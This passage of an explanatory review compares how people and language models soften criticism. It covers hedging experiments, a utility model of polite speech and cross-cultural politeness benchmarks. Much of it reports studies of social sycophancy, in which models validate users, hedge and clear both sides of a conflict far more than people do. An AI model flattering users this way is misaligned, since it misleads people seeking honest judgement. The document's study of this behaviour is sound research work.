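Different coders can also produce different totals. Zhao and Hawkins compared sets of labels with a measure that is 0 when two sets use the strategies in identical proportions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels differed from the corrected ones by 0.026, and GPT-4.1's by 0.073. The difference between people's replies and models' replies was only 0.023, so uncorrected labels from a language model could easily hide a difference of this size or create one. Zhao and Hawkins applied the corrected labels to both groups, so a consistent error in those labels would partly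 cancel out. The comparison would be more reliable if two people coded each reply separately without knowing its source.

### Choosing from eight replies

In the first experiment, models completed "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Zhao and Hawkins ran 11 models on 208 scenes, 30 times each, and compared their choices with people's choices in an earlier experiment.

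| Model | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.17 |

Like people, the best-fitting open model, Llama 3.3 70B, said that bad work "wasn't terrible" when its goal was to be both kind and informative. Post-training made little difference to the two large open models, so they seem to learn most of this pattern from human text. However, models nearly always gave the same answer to the same scene, while people's answers varied.

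Zhao and Hawkins report that models matched people less well when the only goal was to be informative, because the models sometimes kept softening their wording where people said "It was bad". This result depends on the choice of statistic. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the ordinary correlation is 0.88 for the kind goal and 0.46 for the informative one, but the rank correlations are 0.67 and 0.86, which reverses the order. GPT-4o did slightly better on the informative goal by both measures.

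### Writing a reply freely

In the second experiment, 156 people in the US and UK wrote 624 replies in their own words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B wrote another 624 after being told to be short and concise. Only 35 of the 1,248 replies softened a verdict with a phrase like "wasn't terrible", so the eight-option task is weak evidence of how people or models usually soften criticism.

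People and models both used more positive politeness as the rating rose. People also used less negative politeness when the work was good, but models kept hedging. This difference was clearest when the goal was to be informative about work that deserved two or three hearts. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training may have taught models to prioritize avoiding harm over building rapport.

The difference between people and models is statistically reliable but small, at 0.023. On the same measure, replies to 0-heart and 3-heart work differ by 0.286, about 12 times as much. A reply's strategies depend far more on what it has to convey than on whether a person or a model wrote it. This fits Brown and Levinson's expectation that heavier threats bring different kinds of softening.

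Some of the models' caution may come from adding criticisms that they then soften. When Jenny's poem deserved two hearts and the goal was to be informative, one person called it "pretty good", while a model added that there was "room for improvement in a few places". A fairer comparison would first check how often people and models criticize, then compare their strategies only in replies that contain criticism.

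Another 156 people read pairs of replies to the same scene and preferred the model's reply to the human one 66% of the time. Their preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative (72%) and weakest when the scene gave no goal (58%). The preferred and rejected replies didn't differ significantly in their mix of strategies, so the hedging evidently didn't deter them.

However, they were judging invented characters. Somebody whose own poem gets carefully hedged praise might suspect hidden criticism, as Brown and Levinson's account of excessive caution would predict. Zhao and Hawkins raise this possibility but did not test how recipients interpret the replies.

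The study also provides little evidence about distance and power. Some of the multiple-choice prompts described the expert as a friend, a colleague or a critic, but this hardly changed how closely the models matched people overall. The situation clearly does affect how models speak, since the Werewolf players made mostly bald remarks.

### Honesty, kindness and looking good

A formal alternative to a list of strategies comes from Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, the source of the eight-option task. Their speaker gives every possible remark a score, called its utility:

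U(w) = ω_inf × ln P(s | w) + ω_soc × E[V | w] + ω_pres × ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Here w is the remark and s is the speaker's true opinion, measured in hearts. The first term is higher when the listener is more likely to guess that opinion. The second is the number of hearts that the remark leads the listener to expect, so it rewards remarks that make the listener feel good. The third is higher when the listener is more likely to think that the speaker has φ, the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. C is the penalty for extra words, and the three ω values are the weights of the three goals.

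The speaker chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(α × U). When α is high, the speaker nearly always picks the remark with the highest score.

Suppose a poem deserves 0 hearts, and the listener would react to three possible remarks as follows. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores any penalty for extra words.

| Remark | Chance the listener guesses 0 hearts | Hearts the listener expects | Chance the listener thinks the speaker is both honest and kind |
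|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 0.2 | 10% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 10% | 1.5 | 60% |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | 2.7 | 10% |

If the speaker gives honesty and kindness half the weight each and ignores appearances, "It wasn't terrible" scores 0.5 × ln 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.40. The next table gives the scores for all three remarks with different weights.

| Remark | Honesty 0.5, kindness 0.5 | Honesty 0.2, kindness 0.8 | Honesty 0.36, kindness 0.11, appearance 0.54 |
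|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | **−0.01** | 0.12 | −1.30 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | −0.40 | 0.74 | **−0.94** |
| "It was amazing" | −0.95 | **1.24** | −2.60 |

With only two goals, the speaker usually either tells the truth or lies. "It wasn't terrible" is the best choice only if honesty has a weight between about 0.34 and 0.38. It becomes the best choice much more easily when speakers also care how they come across, because a vague remark suggests that the speaker is trying to be both honest and kind. With the weights in the last column, which Yoon and colleagues estimated for people with both goals, the speaker would choose "It wasn't terrible" 53% of the time if α is 1, and 81% of the time if α is 4. In the full model, the listener infers the speaker's likely goals from the remark, and these inferences replace the invented percentages in the last column of the first table.

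Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Those who wanted to be both kind and informative about bad work used more negation than those with only one of these goals. The model with all three goals explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. Removing kindness lowered this only to 96%, but a comparison that penalizes extra complexity still favoured the full model by more than 50,000 to 1.

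This formula is more precise than Brown and Levinson's account of the same trade-off, and it explains indirectness partly by the speaker's concern for their own face. But it has no terms for distance, power or imposition. Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights from people's answers under each goal, so the model can't predict how a speaker's words would change if the poet were the speaker's boss. They suggest that the weights could also describe differences between cultures, though that would require data from more than one country.

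### Inferring a model's priorities

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models almost the same scenes, with opinions from 1 to 5 stars, and estimated which weights would best explain the models' answers.

When the prompt gave no goal, models that reasoned before answering projected more honesty relative to kindness than models that didn't, with a φ about 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. More reasoning made no further difference. Telling a model to be informative or kind changed its weights more than the same goals changed people's.

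Murthy and colleagues proposed that a sycophantic model would give a high weight to appearance, give low weights to information and actual kindness, and project kindness. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good. Nobody has yet checked whether it also identifies models that flatter users without being asked.

The weights also fit the models only moderately well. On answers held back from the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights picked at random.

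In a second set of tests, Murthy and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on human or synthetic feedback. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model affected them more than the choice of feedback. However, both starting models had already been post-trained as assistants, so the result doesn't separate the effects of human text from those of post-training. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also doubtful because its choices barely correlated with people's in Zhao and Hawkins's version of the task, and weights fitted to near-random answers don't show a model's priorities.

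### Too much care for the user's face

In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues use the concept of face to define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Most earlier tests checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Social sycophancy can also occur when there is no fact to check, such as when someone asks how to win back a partner who has asked to be left alone.

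The main comparison uses 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o judged each reply for three kinds of behaviour. A model's score is its rate minus the human rate. The table gives the average rates for 11 models.

| Measure | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassuring users that their feelings or views are right | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
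| Framing | Accepting the assumptions behind the question | 88% | 60% |

The gap was about as large for 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that the poster did. *Social Sycophancy*, the 2025 version of the study, gives the example of someone who left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins. A person replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

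A model might tell a poster they weren't at fault because its standards differ from those of Reddit users, rather than to protect the poster's face. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,591 conflicts, each told from both sides. A model with consistent standards should blame the same side whichever side is asking. On average, the models told both sides that they weren't at fault in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on a human baseline.

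The other three measures do depend on one. The scores are repeatable, since *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) rejudged the benchmark's human replies and got similar rates for the advice questions: 19% for validation, 19% for indirectness and 63% for framing. But only 4% of the human replies were indirect on the Reddit forum, which exists for strangers to give blunt verdicts. A friend answering the same question might sound much more like a model.

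The gap in indirectness is also far larger than the difference Zhao and Hawkins found. They gave people and models the same instructions about the scene and kept the replies short, whereas the advice study compared replies that people had written elsewhere with replies that models wrote with no length limit. A longer reply has more room for a hedge, and the cooking simulations showed that even the user's manner can change reply length. Some of the 63-point gap may therefore come from length and setting.

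*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows another limit of the measures. It rewrote human replies to show that the writer had listened, and almost all of the new versions counted as more validating or more positive. Saying "I can see why that hurt" before disagreeing is ordinary positive politeness, but it raises the validation score just as flattery does.

Cheng and colleagues also treat a failure to correct the user as protecting negative face, whereas for Brown and Levinson, correcting someone mainly threatens positive face. Reclassifying the behaviours wouldn't change any of the rates, which suggests that the theory helped the researchers decide what to look for but doesn't explain what they found.

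The feedback used for post-training may be part of the explanation. In three collections of advice replies that people or models had compared, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, versus 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, versus 54%. These differences fit that explanation, but they are much smaller than the gaps between models and people, so training would have to amplify them considerably.

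People seem to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants had more trust in a sycophantic model's abilities and morals. It also tested friendly phrases such as "Hey there" separately, and these slightly changed how participants saw the model but didn't affect how they judged their own conflicts. Warm wording therefore seems less of a concern than telling users they are right.

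### Whether the user's wording changes it

If models protect the user's face, they should do so less when the user isn't the person in the story. Cheng and colleagues tested this by rewriting posts in the third person. For posts where the community had found the poster at fault, GPT-4o's validation fell from 76 points above the human rate to 32, and its indirectness fell from 87 points to 43. Its acceptance of the poster's assumptions rose slightly, from 34 points to 41. The models' verdicts barely changed. When GPT-4o had to judge both sides of a conflict, it cleared both in 35% of cases instead of 40%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate stayed at about two-thirds.

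Users can also ask for bluntness, but a model that criticizes more doesn't necessarily judge better. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 tests, adding a request for "direct advice, even if critical" reduced the share of guilty posters that GPT-4o cleared from 52% to 41%, but raised the share of innocent posters it blamed from 5% to 10%. Llama 4 Scout became much harsher, clearing only 8% of the guilty instead of 34% but blaming 77% of the innocent instead of 38%.

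Neither change is one of tone, in the sense of courtesy or insult. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) report the nearest experiment in *Sweet Talkers*. They wrote 300 requests for relationship advice and phrased each as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command. They also wrote versions of all four that assumed the user was right. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 2,400 prompts and then a follow-up, "Are you sure?"

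Choi and colleagues found that grammatical form alone made no consistent difference to social sycophancy. Whether the user took a side mattered more, and the gap grew after the follow-up question. This suggests that models treat "Tell me what to do" and "What should I do?" similarly, but the scoring makes the result uncertain. On framing, the automatic judge scored GPT-5 Mini's first replies 13 points lower than people did when the prompt was a statement, and 19 points higher when it was a question. That 32-point shift in error could hide a real effect or create a false one. The study didn't test insults or thanks, so it remains unclear whether rude users get less flattery.

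*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found different rates of social sycophancy in replies from chat interfaces and replies from the interfaces that developers use. Most of the experiments described here used developer interfaces, so their figures may not match what people see in a chat window.

### Persian offers and Chinese sarcasm

A Persian shopkeeper may tell a customer there is no need to pay. The customer is supposed to insist, and the shopkeeper to accept in the end. This is *taarof*, a system of ritual courtesy in which people make offers they don't expect others to accept and refuse things they would like. For example, a guest may claim not to be hungry, and someone complimented on a possession may offer to give it away.

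*We Politely Insist* (2025) builds a benchmark from scenes like these and argues in its subtitle that a model "Must Learn the Persian Art of Taarof". The scenes show why counting polite phrases isn't enough. "That's so generous of you, thank you!" would count as polite on any list of English politeness strategies, but a customer who says it and leaves without paying makes a serious mistake. A coder has to know which reply the situation calls for, and that is closer to Ide's discernment than to a choice among Brown and Levinson's strategies. Insisting can be considerate, as it is in Gu's dinner invitation.

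Mock politeness presents the opposite problem, because courteous words convey an insult. For example, someone might greet a friend who is late to a barbecue restaurant by thanking such a busy man for honouring the place with his presence. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. About 60 came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated.

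| Model | Instructions only | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen Max | 72% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen Turbo | 78% | 78% | 87% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 86% | 91% | 86% |
| Kimi K2 | 82% | 85% | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi reliably recognized open rudeness but often mistook mock politeness for real politeness. Definitions that described the mismatch between words and situation reduced this confusion.

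They conclude that Chinese models do better than American ones, but GPT-5.1 was the only American model, and it beat both Qwen models when all of them were given only instructions. With 100 dialogues, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The study also gives no score for native speakers, who might disagree about some of the dialogues, such as an interview in which an actor laughs and agrees to play an ugly character. A score of 86% could therefore be close to human performance or well below it.

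Recognizing sarcasm doesn't show how a model speaks Chinese. None of these studies shows whether a model's replies become more direct when the user writes in Hebrew or less direct when the user writes in Japanese. Zhao and Hawkins worked in English, as did Cheng and colleagues. The poem scenes would be a good starting point for a test because they fix the speaker's real opinion. Native speakers of each language would write their own replies, and coders who didn't know who or what wrote each reply would compare them with the model's.

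Evaluators should compare the model's replies in each language with those of local people, because comparing Hebrew replies directly with Japanese ones would mix the model's habits with the grammar of the two languages. A model that had learned local norms would be about equally close to local people in both languages, while one that had carried over its English habits would probably hedge too much in the language whose speakers hedge less.
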